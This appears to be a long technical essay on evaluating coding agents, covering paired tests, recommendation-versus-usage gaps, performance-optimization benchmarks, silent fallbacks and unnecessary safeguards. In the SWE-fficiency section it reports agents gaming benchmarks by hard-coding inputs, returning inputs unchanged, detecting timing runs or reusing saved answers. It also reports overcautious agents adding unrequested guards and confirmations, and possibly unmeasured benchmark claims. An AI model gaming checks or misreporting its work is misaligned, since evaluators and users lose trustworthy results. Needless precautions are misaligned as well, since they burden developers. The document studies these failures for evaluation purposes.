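A paired test gives an agent the same task twice with one requirement changed. It needs no reference solution, and it directly measures whether the agent's choice depends on the problem. Everything except the requirement has to stay the same, because agents can react strongly to details that look irrelevant. In one of Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the repository held the same number of examples of a coding pattern in every run, and only the file containing them changed. That alone could move the share of runs that adopted the pattern from 0% to 100%. If the two versions of a task were tested in slightly different repositories, the results could easily differ for reasons unrelated to the requirement.

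Suppose a team writes two briefs for a small service that returns price quotes. The first describes a prototype for a demonstration to ten people. The second is identical except that the service must answer 99% of requests within two milliseconds under heavy load. The team gives the agent each brief 20 times, from a clean start each time, and records which programming language it chooses. The numbers below are invented.

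| Language chosen (invented data) | Prototype brief | Strict latency brief |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 17 | 13 |
| Go | 2 | 5 |
| Rust | 1 | 2 |
| Total runs | 20 | 20 |

Let *p*(*c*) be the share of prototype runs that chose option *c*, and *q*(*c*) the share of latency runs that did. The difference between the two distributions is

½ × Σ |*p*(*c*) − *q*(*c*)|, summed over all options *c*.

The total variation distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no option in common. Here it is ½ × (0.20 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 0.20, so the agent would have to change its pick in a fifth of the runs to turn one distribution into the other.

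A difference of 0.20 could easily be chance, because two batches of 20 runs with the same brief would differ by about 0.14 on average with choices spread like these. Python's share fell by 20 percentage points, but the 95% interval for that change runs from a fall of 44 points to a rise of 7. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a two-sided *p*-value of 0.27. Python would have had to fall from 17 runs to 10 for the result to be significant at the 5% level. If the true shares were 85% and 65%, the team would need roughly 70 runs of each brief for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

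So the invented result doesn't establish that the agent ignores latency. If several hundred runs still showed almost no difference, the team could conclude that the requirement has little effect on the choice of language. But the choice might still suit both briefs. Python would be fine if the limit were half a second, and an agent might meet a strict limit by keeping Python and moving the slow part into a compiled library. The team can check by timing the 13 Python services under load. If a service misses the limit and the Go or Rust versions meet it, Python was a poor fit for that service.

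A large difference between the briefs doesn't prove that the agent is fitting its choice to the task. It might switch to Rust whenever the word "latency" appears, even if any language could meet the limit. A third brief can test this by setting a latency limit so loose that it should not matter. If the agent still abandons Python, it is responding to the word. Rewording the prototype brief without changing its meaning can also show how much the picks change for no good reason.

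The test should also include at least one brief that favours the agent's default and one that counts against it. An agent that always chose Rust would look excellent on a brief that required low latency, but a brief for a one-off data analysis would show that it was not fitting the language to the task. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) used a similar design in 40 small projects where the instruction file asked for one convention and the existing code followed another. For each of the 16 kinds of convention, the two options swapped places between the file and the code in different projects, so that a model's general preference for one option could not favour either outcome.

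Paired tests are particularly useful for checking an agent's stated reasons. In Amplifying's tests, Claude Fable 5 justified one of its home-made caches by saying that the service ran as a single process. That reason is sensible, and it can be tested by changing the brief to say that the service runs on four machines. The agent should then pick Redis or something else that the machines can share. If it still writes the same private cache, the stated reason did not determine the choice.

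### Comparing advice with code

Twist and colleagues also asked each model to list, in order, the best libraries or languages for each project, and compared that ranking with how often the model had actually used each one. They measured the match with Kendall's tau, which considers every pair of options and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order. The version they used allows for ties:

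τ = (*A* − *O*) / √[(*N* − *T*₁)(*N* − *T*₂)],

where *A* is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, *O* the number in opposite order, *N* the total number of pairs, and *T*₁ and *T*₂ the pairs tied in each ranking. A value of 1 means complete agreement, −1 means complete reversal, and 0 means no overall relationship.

For the web server, GPT-4o mini recommended Go first, Rust second, JavaScript third and Python eighth in a list of twelve. Its code used JavaScript in 73% of responses, Python in 28% and Go in 2%. The other nine languages tie for last place in use. Of the 66 pairs of languages, 36 are tied in use, 22 are in the same order in both rankings and 8 are in the opposite order, so τ = 14/√(66 × 30), or about 0.31. This is mild agreement, although the model almost never used the language it recommended first.

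For libraries, only 9 of the 40 combinations of model and project had a statistically significant correlation:

| Project | Significant values of τ |
|---|---|
| Deep learning | GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.57 |
| Distributed computing | GPT-4o mini 0.41, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.60, Claude 3.5 Haiku 0.60 |
| Web scraper | GPT-4o mini 0.49, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.42, Qwen 2.5 Coder 0.55, DeepSeek LLM 0.60, Mistral 7B 0.73 |
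| Database | None |
| Web server | None |

For languages, none of the 40 was significant.

The missing values exaggerate the inconsistency, because Kendall's τ is a poor measure for a model that always picks the same option. All eight models recommended SQLAlchemy first for the database project and used it in at least 99% of responses, yet none of them has a significant τ there. When a model recommends *n* options and always uses the first, every pair that includes that option agrees and all the others are tied, so τ is √(2/*n*), or 0.45 for ten options. The usual test statistic is then √[3(*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1)], which is below 1.73 for any *n*, short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level.

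A simpler comparison, between the language a model ranked first and the one it used most, gives firmer evidence. The two matched in only 7 of the 40 combinations. For the trading platform, seven models recommended C++ first and Llama recommended Rust, but seven of the eight then wrote mostly Python. These models could name a more suitable language, so ignorance of the alternatives doesn't explain the choice. The mismatch could still be reasonable if the recommendation was for the finished platform and the code was a first sketch.

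The gap between the languages the models recommended and the ones they used shrank when Twist and colleagues told GPT-4o mini and Qwen to rank languages for the task first, then use the ranking when writing the code. The most-used language matched the earlier top recommendation in eight of ten combinations of model and task, up from three under the original prompt. GPT-4o mini switched from writing every trading platform in Python to writing every one in C++. Because advice given earlier in a conversation influences the code that follows, anyone measuring the gap should ask for the advice and the code in separate sessions.

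The wording and layout of the question matter too. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which studies how the method of asking affects the gap between language models' stated preferences and their behaviour, notes that people show such a gap as well. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 2,944 pairs of Python snippets. The snippets in a pair solved the same problem but differed in one respect, such as the amount of commenting. Each model chose between two descriptions and, in a separate session, between the two snippets. Llama 3 8B's choices matched 35% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

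Qwen3-8B seemed far more consistent, with a match of 90%. But when the researchers swapped the order of the two options, it never kept its earlier choice, because it had been choosing by position. The models in this study picked between finished snippets rather than writing code, so the figures can't be compared with those of Twist and colleagues. But a list of candidate tools in a prompt also has an order, and a recommendation that changes when the list is shuffled is no basis for judging the code.

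## Checking stock performance optimizations against measurements

Timing a program shows whether an optimization made it faster, while whether a library suits a project is partly a matter of judgment. Agents have default solutions for optimization too. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,262 performance fixes that six coding agents submitted to public projects. The agents' most common remedy was to cache earlier results.

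Shortcut bias is the tendency to speed up code with caches and fast paths instead of reducing the underlying work. A fast path is a quicker route through the code for inputs that meet some condition, such as a table with no missing values. Many caches are worth having, but a shortcut helps only when its condition holds, and an agent that adds one out of habit may not have checked how often that happens.

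### What a cache can gain

Suppose a function takes 200 microseconds per call, and looking up a stored result takes 20. Every call pays for the lookup, and a call that finds nothing stored pays for the function as well. If *h* is the hit rate, meaning the share of calls that find a stored result, the average cost of a call in microseconds is

20 + (1 − *h*) × 200 = 220 − 200*h*.

This is below the original 200 microseconds only if *h* is above 10%. In general, the break-even hit rate is the lookup time divided by the call time, so a fast function needs a much higher hit rate before caching saves time. If the call took only 25 microseconds, the hit rate would have to exceed 80%.

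At a hit rate of 60%, the average call takes 100 microseconds, so the function runs twice as fast. The effect on the whole program depends on how much of the runtime the function accounts for. If its share is *f* and it becomes *s* times faster, the new runtime as a fraction of the old one is

(1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*.

By Amdahl's law, if a function accounts for 8% of the runtime, doubling its speed reduces the runtime to 0.92 + 0.04 = 0.96 of the original, so the program runs only about 4% faster.

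| Hit rate | Average call | Speed of the function | Runtime of the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 220 µs | 0.9 times the original | 0.8% longer |
| 10% | 200 µs | unchanged | unchanged |
| 60% | 100 µs | 2 times | 4.0% shorter |
| 90% | 40 µs | 5 times | 6.4% shorter |
| 100% | 20 µs | 10 times | 7.2% shorter |

Caching a function that takes 8% of the runtime can make the program finish at most 8% sooner. The same cache on a function that takes 80% of the runtime would save 40% at a hit rate of 60%.

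The cache has the same drawbacks in both programs. Storing 50,000 results of 4 kilobytes each takes 200 megabytes of memory. Each program also has to discard a stored result whenever the data behind it changes, and if it misses a change, users see an outdated answer.

Suppose a programmer instead rewrites the function so that every call takes 100 microseconds. At a hit rate of 60%, the rewrite and the cache are equally fast. If the hit rate drops to 20%, the cached function averages 180 microseconds, while the rewritten one takes 100. At 90%, the cached function is faster. A test that repeats the same few inputs will make the cache look better than it is, so the hit rate should be measured in real use.

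### From a profile to a second timing

A profiler is a tool that records how much time a program spends in each of its functions. Checking an optimization takes five steps:

1. Profile the program on a realistic workload to see where the time goes.
2. Estimate the most that the change could save. Speeding up a function that takes 8% of the runtime can't save more than 8%.
3. Make that change and no other.
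4. Time the old and new versions on a realistic workload, several times each.
5. Record what got worse, such as memory use, start-up time or the results for unusual inputs.

The estimate in the second step costs almost nothing and can rule out a cache before anyone writes it.

Agents given a slow program often work on the wrong part of it. *PerfAgent* (2026) lists this among three common failures, along with stopping at the first patch that passes and testing too little to notice broken behaviour. Its workflow gives the agent profiler results and makes it refine its patch repeatedly. With this workflow, agents matched the human expert's speedup twice as often on GSO, a set of 102 optimization tasks, and 2.8 times as often on another set. Profiling probably explains only part of the improvement, since the workflow also addresses the other two failures.

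More direct evidence comes from *Do AI Models Dream of Faster Code?*, in which Yi, Gay and Leitner (2025) gave four models 65 optimization tasks from Java projects such as Kafka and Netty. The models had the source code but could not run a profiler. Some prompts described the performance problem, and some included the benchmark that developers had used to measure it. In one task, the developer had made the benchmark about 145,000 times faster by skipping an expensive calculation. Gemini 2.5 Pro could write this fix but needed help finding where to apply it. Its code ran the benchmark about 118,000 times faster when the prompt included both the description and the benchmark, but only 3% faster when it included one or neither.

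The results also show that skipping the second timing is risky. Human developers did better on average in three of the four projects, but individual results varied widely. In a Netty task, the developer improved performance by 21% by making a queue hand out the most recently used objects first, since these are likely to be in the processor's fast memory already. DeepSeek R1 diagnosed a thread synchronization problem instead. Its patches passed the tests but ran at 34% to 80% of the original speed, depending on the prompt. In a Kafka task, the developer had made the code 1.28 times faster by splitting a lock that stops two threads from changing the same data at once. Gemini found, with only one of the four prompts, that the code could sometimes do without the lock, and its version was 8.81 times faster.

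Small gains are hard to tell from noise. Qi and colleagues cite an experiment in which linking a program's compiled parts in a different order, or changing the size of its environment settings, could make a speedup look like a slowdown. If a program's run time has a standard deviation of 5%, about 25 runs of each version give an 80% chance of detecting a 4% gain. Alternating the two versions on the same machine keeps a slow period from affecting only one of them.

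Choosing the workload takes as much care as timing it. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) reran expert patches from three benchmarks on four types of cloud machine. One of the benchmarks, SWE-Perf, measures speed with the projects' existing unit tests. Only 11 of its 140 expert patches met the benchmark's own standard for a real gain in every rerun. The median change in runtime was 0.03%, far too small to detect against ordinary variation of 1.4 percentage points. Unit tests mostly check that code is correct, and many barely exercise the part that an optimization speeds up.

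Seeing the measurements can also help the agent. In *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of performance-critical code, agents did worse on two groups of tasks when they no longer received a score for each attempt. A team that wants a fast program should therefore give the agent a way to time its work and keep a separate set of inputs for the final check.

### What SWE-fficiency measures

In *SWE-FFICIENCY*, Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) described shortcut bias after testing 15 models on 498 optimization tasks from nine widely used Python libraries, including NumPy, pandas and SciPy. They started with 96,457 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and kept those in which an expert had made the library measurably faster without changing its behaviour. For each one, they wrote a short script that ran slowly before the expert's change.

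The agent receives the slow script and the library as it was before the change. It has three hours and up to 100 actions to make the script run faster without breaking the library's tests. It may edit any part of the library, and it never sees the expert's patch.

The speedup ratio compares the agent's result with the expert's:

speedup ratio = (agent's speedup) / (expert's speedup).

If the expert made the script 5 times faster and the agent made it 1.2 times faster, the ratio is 0.24. A patch that fails the tests counts as no speedup at all. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the ratios,

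*N* / Σ (1/*r*ᵢ),

where *N* is the number of tasks and *r*ᵢ is the ratio on task *i*, with a minimum of 0.001. The highest score was 0.225, for Claude Opus 4.5, followed by 0.157 for GPT-5. An agent that always matched the expert would score 1.

Chen and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5's patches typically achieved almost the same speedup as the expert's, with a median ratio of 0.986. Its score was the highest but still below 0.25, because the score is a harmonic mean, which gives enormous weight to the worst results. For example, the harmonic mean of 1 and 0.01 is about 0.02. One task on which Claude Opus 4.5 had a ratio of 0.00134 carries a third of the weight in its score. Without that task, the score would be about 0.34.

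The table shows six of the models on the public leaderboard at the end of April 2026. The last column gives the score recalculated with a minimum ratio of 0.5, so that no single failure can dominate the score.

| Model | Official score | Median ratio | Tasks where it beat the expert | Score with a minimum of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.225 | 0.986 | 212 of 498 | 0.904 |
| GPT-5 | 0.157 | 0.950 | 228 of 498 | 0.867 |
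| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.155 | 1.006 | 258 of 498 | 0.952 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.148 | 1.004 | 259 of 498 | 0.944 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.102 | 0.993 | 235 of 498 | 0.888 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.031 | 0.497 | 38 of 498 | 0.613 |

A correct patch usually gets a very low ratio only when the expert found a huge speedup. If the expert made a script 500 times faster and the agent doubled its speed, the ratio is 0.004. The official score therefore mostly reflects how often an agent misses the largest gains. Missing such a gain is a serious failure for the script's user, but it doesn't happen on a typical task.

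### Where the agents fell short

Ma and colleagues also compared the functions that agents and experts edited. Over 68% of the experts' gains came from functions that the agent never edited, even though the agent and expert worked in the same file more than 55% of the time. In one pandas task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet optimized a function deep in a chain of calls, while the expert made a larger gain by changing one closer to the start of the chain.

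Editing a different function from the expert is not always a mistake, since there can be several ways to avoid the same work. Choosing the same kind of optimization as the expert also doesn't guarantee the same speed. Chen and colleagues looked at 66 tasks from SWE-fficiency and GSO where none of ten public agent submissions had matched the expert. In 32 of them, the best agent patch used the same broad method as the expert but applied it less thoroughly. In 11 others, the best patch used a different method and still reached at least 90% of the expert's speed.

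When the agents fell short of the expert, they had also stopped early, typically after 30 to 50 of their 100 actions. Ma and colleagues think that agents accept the first measurable speedup and stop looking for a larger one. An agent at that point has a faster script and passing tests, and passing tests may be much of what its training rewarded. A short run is a reason for concern when the profile still shows one function taking most of the time, but not by itself, since the shortest runs were the ones that beat the expert.

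The clearest example of shortcut bias is a pandas task about comparing columns of data stored in Arrow, a format designed for fast processing. After each comparison, pandas converted the result into ordinary Python objects, which is slow. The expert avoided the conversion by keeping the values and a record of which ones were missing in compact arrays, making the script 20.5 times faster. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a fast path for results with no missing values, making the script 2.3 times faster. The expert's code also treats results with and without missing values separately, so a special case doesn't prove that a patch is poor, and it matters more whether the slow work remains.

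Other agents added checks for whether an object was being compared with itself, or caches that stayed in memory after the script had finished with them. The experts more often moved loops into compiled code or reduced the work done for each item. These are Ma and colleagues' impressions from reading patches, supported by examples but no count, so the study doesn't establish how common shortcut bias is. GPT-5 mini beat the expert in a task about converting a pandas column into a dictionary, making the script 1.98 times faster compared with 1.38, although Ma and colleagues consider its version harder to maintain.

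Some shortcuts worked only on the test script. Agents hard-coded the expected size or type of the data, so a slightly different input would lose the speedup. One patch made a pandas function return its input unchanged, which was fast and passed the timing run but gave other users wrong results. Some agents tried to detect when the benchmark was timing them, or to save answers from one timing run for the next, and the researchers had to add checks to block this.

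*PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) tested seven combinations of agent and model on twelve tasks and likewise found that large speedups could come from shortcuts or faulty measurement. Testing with fresh inputs exposes much of this. *HPCAgent-Bench* generates new inputs for each timing from numbers that the agent can't see, and it flagged only 54 of 10,633 submissions as suspicious.

Letting a model write the only workload is also unwise. Ma and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash each expert patch and asked it to write a script to time the patch. In 47% of cases, the script showed no significant speedup, although the patch had a real one.

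### Results from newer models

The 15 models in the original study all date from 2025. By the end of April 2026, the leaderboard listed Claude Opus 4.6 with a lower score than Claude Opus 4.5, even though it had a higher median ratio and 46 more wins against the expert. On GSO, which counts how often an agent matches the expert, Opus 4.6 scored 41% and Opus 4.5 scored 26%. In June 2026, LLM Stats' *SWE-fficiency* page listed a score of 0.348 for MiniMax M3. That is about 50% higher than the best score in the original study, but close to what Opus 4.5 would have scored without its single worst task, so we can't tell from the headline score whether typical patches have improved.

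The median ratio and the GSO result suggest that they have, at least from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6. More broadly, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that models were improving quickly at work relevant to AI research, and that these abilities were becoming harder to measure. The remaining gap to the experts is small if you can choose among agents. For 384 of the 450 SWE-fficiency and GSO tasks that gave stable measurements, at least one of the ten public submissions matched or beat the expert.

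*Accelerate Bench* (2026) tested 16 agents on 32 tasks that required speeding up whole applications, many of them scientific. The agents differed in how much faster they made the programs rather than in whether the programs still gave correct results, so a test suite alone would have been little help in choosing an agent.

### What agents and people submit to real projects

*How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) found that agents mostly submit the same kinds of optimizations as human programmers. We might expect them to differ more if agents strongly preferred shortcuts. The researchers, based at Purdue University, compared 1,130 pull requests by agents with 1,130 by people, drawn from the same set of public projects and the same weeks, up to June 2026. Three language models sorted each change into one of 59 patterns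 in nine categories, and the researchers kept a label when at least two models agreed.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Improve memory use or data layout | 33.2% | 33.3% |
| Improve the algorithm | 21.2% | 20.8% |
| Improve input, output or synchronization | 8.8% | 12.0% |
| Accepted into the project | 54.4% | 73.3% |
| Benchmarks as the main evidence, whole period | 46.1% | 57.2% |
| Benchmarks as the main evidence, second quarter of 2026 | 60.1% | 58.7% |

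No category differed by more than 3.2 percentage points between agents and people. The agents used 44 of the 59 patterns and the people used 43. The agents' changes had a median length of 130.5 changed lines, compared with 81 for the people's.

Among pull requests that gave evidence for their claims, 51.4% of agents' and 39.3% of people's relied mainly on reasoning about the code without running it, such as an argument that the new version makes fewer passes over the data. In the second quarter of 2025, only 31.6% of agents' pull requests with evidence relied mainly on benchmarks, but a year later that share had almost doubled and matched people's.

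An earlier pilot by the same group, *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (Peng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), found a wider gap. It examined 324 pull requests by agents and 83 by people. Among those that made a meaningful performance change, 45.7% of the agents' pull requests and 63.6% of the people's reported some check of the speedup. One agent claimed a 7,400-fold speedup but included no benchmark code. The pilot's data ended in August 2025, and its human examples came from more popular projects than its agent examples, which may have widened the gap. In the larger study, about four in five pull requests from each group reported a check.

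A benchmark reported in a pull request may not be sound. The Purdue researchers read the pull requests but did not run the code, and they warn that agents may have learned to write convincing benchmark reports without measuring any better. For agents and people alike, about half the pull requests with evidence gave no performance figure that the researchers' software could extract.

Caching and buffering (collecting data in memory to handle it in larger batches) normally use extra memory to save time. The researchers found 96 caching or buffering changes whose authors reported a runtime gain based on a benchmark or profile, but only 17 of those reports also mentioned an adverse effect on memory. The share was similarly low for agents (10 of 55) and people (7 of 41). The other changes may have used too little extra memory to mention, but a reviewer could not tell that from the report.

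### How both findings can be true

The Purdue study counts kinds of optimization, so a cache that saves 4% of a program's runtime gets the same label as one that saves 40%. SWE-fficiency measures how much time optimizations save. In the pandas example, the expert and the agent changed the same few lines for the same purpose, but one version was about nine times faster than the other. An agent can use the same methods as people and still apply them in the wrong place or stop too soon.

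The two studies also compare agents with different sets of human changes. SWE-fficiency includes only successful changes by experts, in libraries where speed matters a great deal. The Purdue sample includes whatever people chose to submit to a wide range of projects, and about a quarter of those submissions had not been accepted when the researchers collected them. Agents could easily resemble this broader group and still miss some of the best changes made to NumPy or pandas. People take shortcuts too, and nothing in the Purdue study suggests that agents take them more often than the average contributor.

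Qi and colleagues found little support for reading the lower acceptance rate as a sign that agents' optimizations are worse. In their sample, maintainers accepted 57% of the agents' fixes they had decided on. Acceptance rose from about a third to 70% with the agent's past record in the project. It differed even more between projects that rarely accept changes from agents and those that usually do. The type of problem, the type of fix and the evidence supplied made no clear difference. Maintainers gave no reason for 61% of the rejections.

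### Whether the promised speedup arrives

Qi and colleagues also ran 30 of the fixes, choosing ones that maintainers had accepted and that included a change to the tests. Of these, 18 delivered the improvement the agent had claimed, 3 delivered less, and 9 gave no significant gain or made the program slower. With only 30 cases, the true success rate for fixes like these could be from about 42% to 75%. More worryingly, 14 of the 30 changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests did not cover.

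The researchers also managed to run 23 rejected fixes that came with a reported measurement, and they confirmed only 6 of the claims. This is weaker evidence against the agents, because the researchers used just three runs, mostly with workloads built by an agent. Ma and colleagues' experiment with Gemini shows that a poor workload can hide a real speedup.

In one case, maintainers accepted an agent's performance fix although nobody reported repeating its measurement. The agent, Devin, rewrote a slow function in Cal.com, a program for booking appointments. It reported that the time to process hundreds of date ranges had fallen from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds, and it added a test that would fail if the function took more than 2 seconds. One maintainer suggested lowering the limit to 1 second, another approved the fix, and it was merged 1.1 hours after Devin submitted it. Changing the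 algorithm was probably the right approach, since the old version compared every time slot with every date range. But even with the 1-second limit, the function could become 14 times slower than Devin reported and still pass the test. Only 11% of the agents' fixes in the study included a performance test.

### Improving code that experts have already tuned

Agents can now do much more than add a cache. In *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents the source code of advanced solvers, programs that search for good solutions to problems such as planning a short route through thousands of cities. The agents included Codex with GPT-6-Astra, which worked on route planning and factory scheduling, and Kimi Code with Kimi K3. The agents chose what to change, tested it on practice problems and submitted a final version, which the researchers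 then tested on problems the agents had never seen. In route planning, the largest practice problem had 19,402 cities, and the unseen problems had 21,215 to 47,608.

The agents improved several of the solvers, and in multiple areas the gains carried over to the unseen problems. This is good evidence that current agents can make improvements to an algorithm that don't depend on one test input. When they wrote solvers from scratch, they beat the human-designed programs on factory scheduling but fell far behind on route planning, glass cutting and truck loading.

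EAX, the most sophisticated route planner, keeps a pool of routes and combines them to produce better ones. The researchers also tried reducing the pool from 300 routes to 100 without changing the code, and the agents' rewrites gained no more than this kind of simple adjustment. The rewrites would have looked successful if the researchers had compared them only with the original settings. A fair test of an agent's optimization therefore includes a third timing, of the old code with adjusted settings, because a setting is easier to maintain than a rewritten algorithm.

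## Finding structure and safeguards nobody asked for

Timing can show whether an agent's cache was worth adding. It is harder to measure the value of the error handling, extra layers and options that agents add for cases that may never arise. Each of these is good practice in some projects, so a reviewer has to work out which ones the current project needs. Tests don't help much, because extra code rarely makes them fail.

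### Fallbacks

A fallback is a second, simpler code path that runs when the intended one fails. *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks* gives the example of a wiki whose pages Goedecke wanted to group by topic. The Louvain method suits this task because it looks for clusters of pages that link to each other more than to the rest. But an agent will usually also write a fallback, such as grouping the pages alphabetically if the Louvain method fails.

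Suppose the Louvain step does fail, perhaps because a library is missing:

1. The program collects the links between pages and passes them to the Louvain function.
2. The function raises an error.
3. An error handler catches the error and sorts the pages by name.
4. The handler returns alphabetical groups in the same format as real clusters.
5. The site displays the groups, and a test that every page belongs to a group passes.

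The result can look right, since "Roman law" and "Roman roads" are also close together alphabetically. If the developer then changes a Louvain setting, the groups stay the same, and the developer may conclude that the setting doesn't matter.

A failure that happens only sometimes is harder to notice. If the fallback runs in a share *f* of cases, the average quality score is

(1 − *f*) × (score of the main method) + *f* × (score of the fallback).

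A measured score of 0.65 could mean that the main method always scores 0.65, or that it scores 0.9 when it works but fails half the time, and the fallback then scores 0.4. The first case needs a better method, and the second needs a bug fix.

Goedecke has seen agents return a hard-coded reply when a request to an AI model fails, and fill gaps in downloaded data with placeholders. Goedecke finds these fallbacks most harmful in prototypes, where people judge an idea by its results and seldom read the code line by line. In a change to an existing product, a reviewer can delete the fallback before accepting the change.

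A fallback is worth keeping when the lesser result is still useful and somebody learns that the main path failed. For example, a map that shows saved data when the connection drops is better than a blank screen, provided it labels the data as old.

A developer can test whether a fallback is silent by making the main path fail on purpose. For the wiki, the developer could insert an error at the start of the Louvain function, run the program as a user would, and see whether it stops, labels the result as a fallback or alerts anyone. If the groups appear as usual and nobody sees a warning, the fallback is silent, even if the program records the error in a log that nobody reads.

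The same test works on monitoring code. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an audit of a system built on language models. The audit reported that all its rules held, because its summary counted failed checks but not checks that had crashed. Later, 67 checks passed for months without running any code, because the program looked for their code in the wrong field. Someone discovered this fault by deliberately breaking what a new check was supposed to protect and seeing that the check still passed.

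### Catch-all error handling

Silent fallbacks often depend on an error handler that catches too much. A catch-all handler intercepts every error, including kinds its author never considered. It belongs at the outermost level of a program. In a web server, for example, it should record an unexpected error and send the visitor a plain message instead of letting the server crash.

Handling an error close to its source also has advantages. *CatchAll* (2026) argues that it lets a program recover or stop cleanly and keeps the recovery code beside the code it protects. In 3,200 Android repositories, more than 85% of explicit error-handling code used try-catch blocks, so a try-catch block in an agent's code is not suspicious in itself.

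An error handler can hide faults when it treats different errors alike. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2026) gives an example from Dynaconf, a Python library that loads a program's settings. Its loader handled every import error as if the settings module didn't exist, and tried to load the settings by file name instead. If the module existed but contained a faulty import, the loader hid the fault. The fix was to catch only the error for a missing module and let the others through. Luo and colleagues excluded projects written mostly by AI, so people probably wrote the original handler.

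A reviewer can search a change for error handlers that don't name a specific error, such as `except Exception` in Python, and for options such as `errors='ignore'`. For each one, the reviewer can ask which error is expected there and what the rest of the program receives after it occurs. An empty list or a zero is a bad sign because it could also be a real result, so the calling code can't detect the error.

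### Guards against failures that can't happen

Luo and colleagues also tested whether agents add protection only where it is needed. They built 200 paired tests from 50 open-source projects. The two versions in each pair differ in one fact, which determines whether a particular precaution makes sense.

In one pair, the agent has to replace two expressions with a function that exists only in Python 3.10 and later. One version of the project supports nothing older, so a fallback for older versions is useless. The other version contains a note that a separate tool, still built for Python 3.8, copies these files, which makes the fallback reasonable.

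Eight models ran every task three times in Claude Code or Codex, for a total of 9,600 runs. A language model then judged whether each run contained the relevant precaution, and its judgments matched human labels in 96.5% of 200 test cases.

| Fact that makes the precaution unnecessary | Runs with the precaution, fact absent | Runs with the precaution, fact present |
|---|---|---|
| The failure can't happen | 39.2% | 30.2% |
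| Someone or something else handles it | 21.8% | 20.9% |
| The user set a limit on the checking | 78.5% | 26.4% |
| The user has already decided or accepted the risk | 54.0% | 19.3% |

The agents responded strongly to what the user had told them and weakly, if at all, to the first two kinds of fact. Those facts are mostly in the repository, for example in a list of supported versions, so the agents may have missed them rather than ignored them. A reviewer who finds an odd guard should look at the project's type declarations, supported versions and automated checks, since the agent may not have considered them.

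When the fact was present, the share of runs with unnecessary precautions ranged from 11.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 58.7% for Claude Opus 5. Luo and colleagues built the tasks around situations in which agents had overreacted before, so these are not rates for everyday work. The rates also include repeated test runs and needless requests for confirmation, which add nothing to the code.

The extra work bothered developers. Twenty of them rated 800 completed runs on a five-point scale, giving an average of 2.58 to runs with unnecessary precautions and 3.85 to the rest. They would have accepted 38% of the runs with unnecessary precautions unchanged, compared with 78% of the others. The gap may have been wider because the developers could see the fact that made the precaution pointless.

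### Wrappers, options and unused generality

Extra structure is harder to recognize than an extra guard, because it usually looks like careful design.

| Addition | What it is for | When it is right | What it costs and how that shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper class | Puts another component behind the project's own interface | The team expects to replace the component or needs a stand-in for tests | Readers follow an extra step that only passes calls along |
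| Configuration option | Lets people change a value without editing code | The value differs between machines or customers | Every installation uses the same value, but the others still need testing |
| Unused generality | Prepares the code for further cases | A second case exists, or outside users rely on the code | An interface has one implementation, or every caller passes the same argument |
| Home-made standard component | Avoids depending on someone else's package | The need is small, or the package is the greater risk | The team has to find faults that a library's many users might already have reported |

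A search for uses finds most of the first three. If a wrapper has one caller and only forwards its calls, deleting it is a quick experiment. Options deserve particular suspicion because each independent on-off option doubles the number of possible configurations. Five such options that nobody requested create 32 configurations to test.

Asking an agent to keep improving its code can add to the problem. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) tested five models on 60 codebases by repeatedly asking them to refactor, or reorganize code without changing what it does. All five kept editing when nothing needed changing, and after deciding to stop, they often resumed if the user asked again. Most of the edits made the code longer without making it better. Since the user requested each round, this is evidence of excessive compliance more than of a tendency to add structure unprompted.

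### Comparing patches with a reference

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that research on coding agents neglects the people who work with them. One of their reasons is that long patches are hard to check. They compared the length in characters of agents' successful patches with that of the human developers' patches on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks based on issues in Python projects. They first removed changes to tests, non-Python files and all newly created files. For every model, more than 15% of the patches were over one and a half times as long as the developer's.

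Two language models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, then read each patch that was longer than its reference and explained the difference with one or more of five labels:

| Label | Typical example | Share of the longer patches |
|---|---|---|
| Verbose implementation | A loop where a built-in function would do | about 60% |
| Scope creep | Features or reformatting that the issue didn't request | 50–65% |
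| Overly defensive | Type checks, broad error handling, unneeded fallbacks | 20–30% |
| Excessive documentation | Comments that explain obvious code | 20–30% |
| Over-engineered | New classes, options or layers where a specific fix would do | about 10% |

Both judges were instructed to assume that the reference was minimal and optimal, and to choose at least one label. No label covered useful extra code. If an agent handled an input that the developer had forgotten, the judges would probably have called the patch overly defensive. The over-engineering figure may be too low, because agents often put unneeded structure in new files, which Wang and colleagues had removed. Small repairs to existing projects also leave less room for new architecture than projects started from scratch.

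### Removing one block at a time

Another approach is to remove part of a patch and see what breaks. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu did this in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), using 6,728 successful patches by 18 models on the same benchmark. They split each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, reverted one block at a time, and reran the task's tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded. They did the same with the developers' patches.

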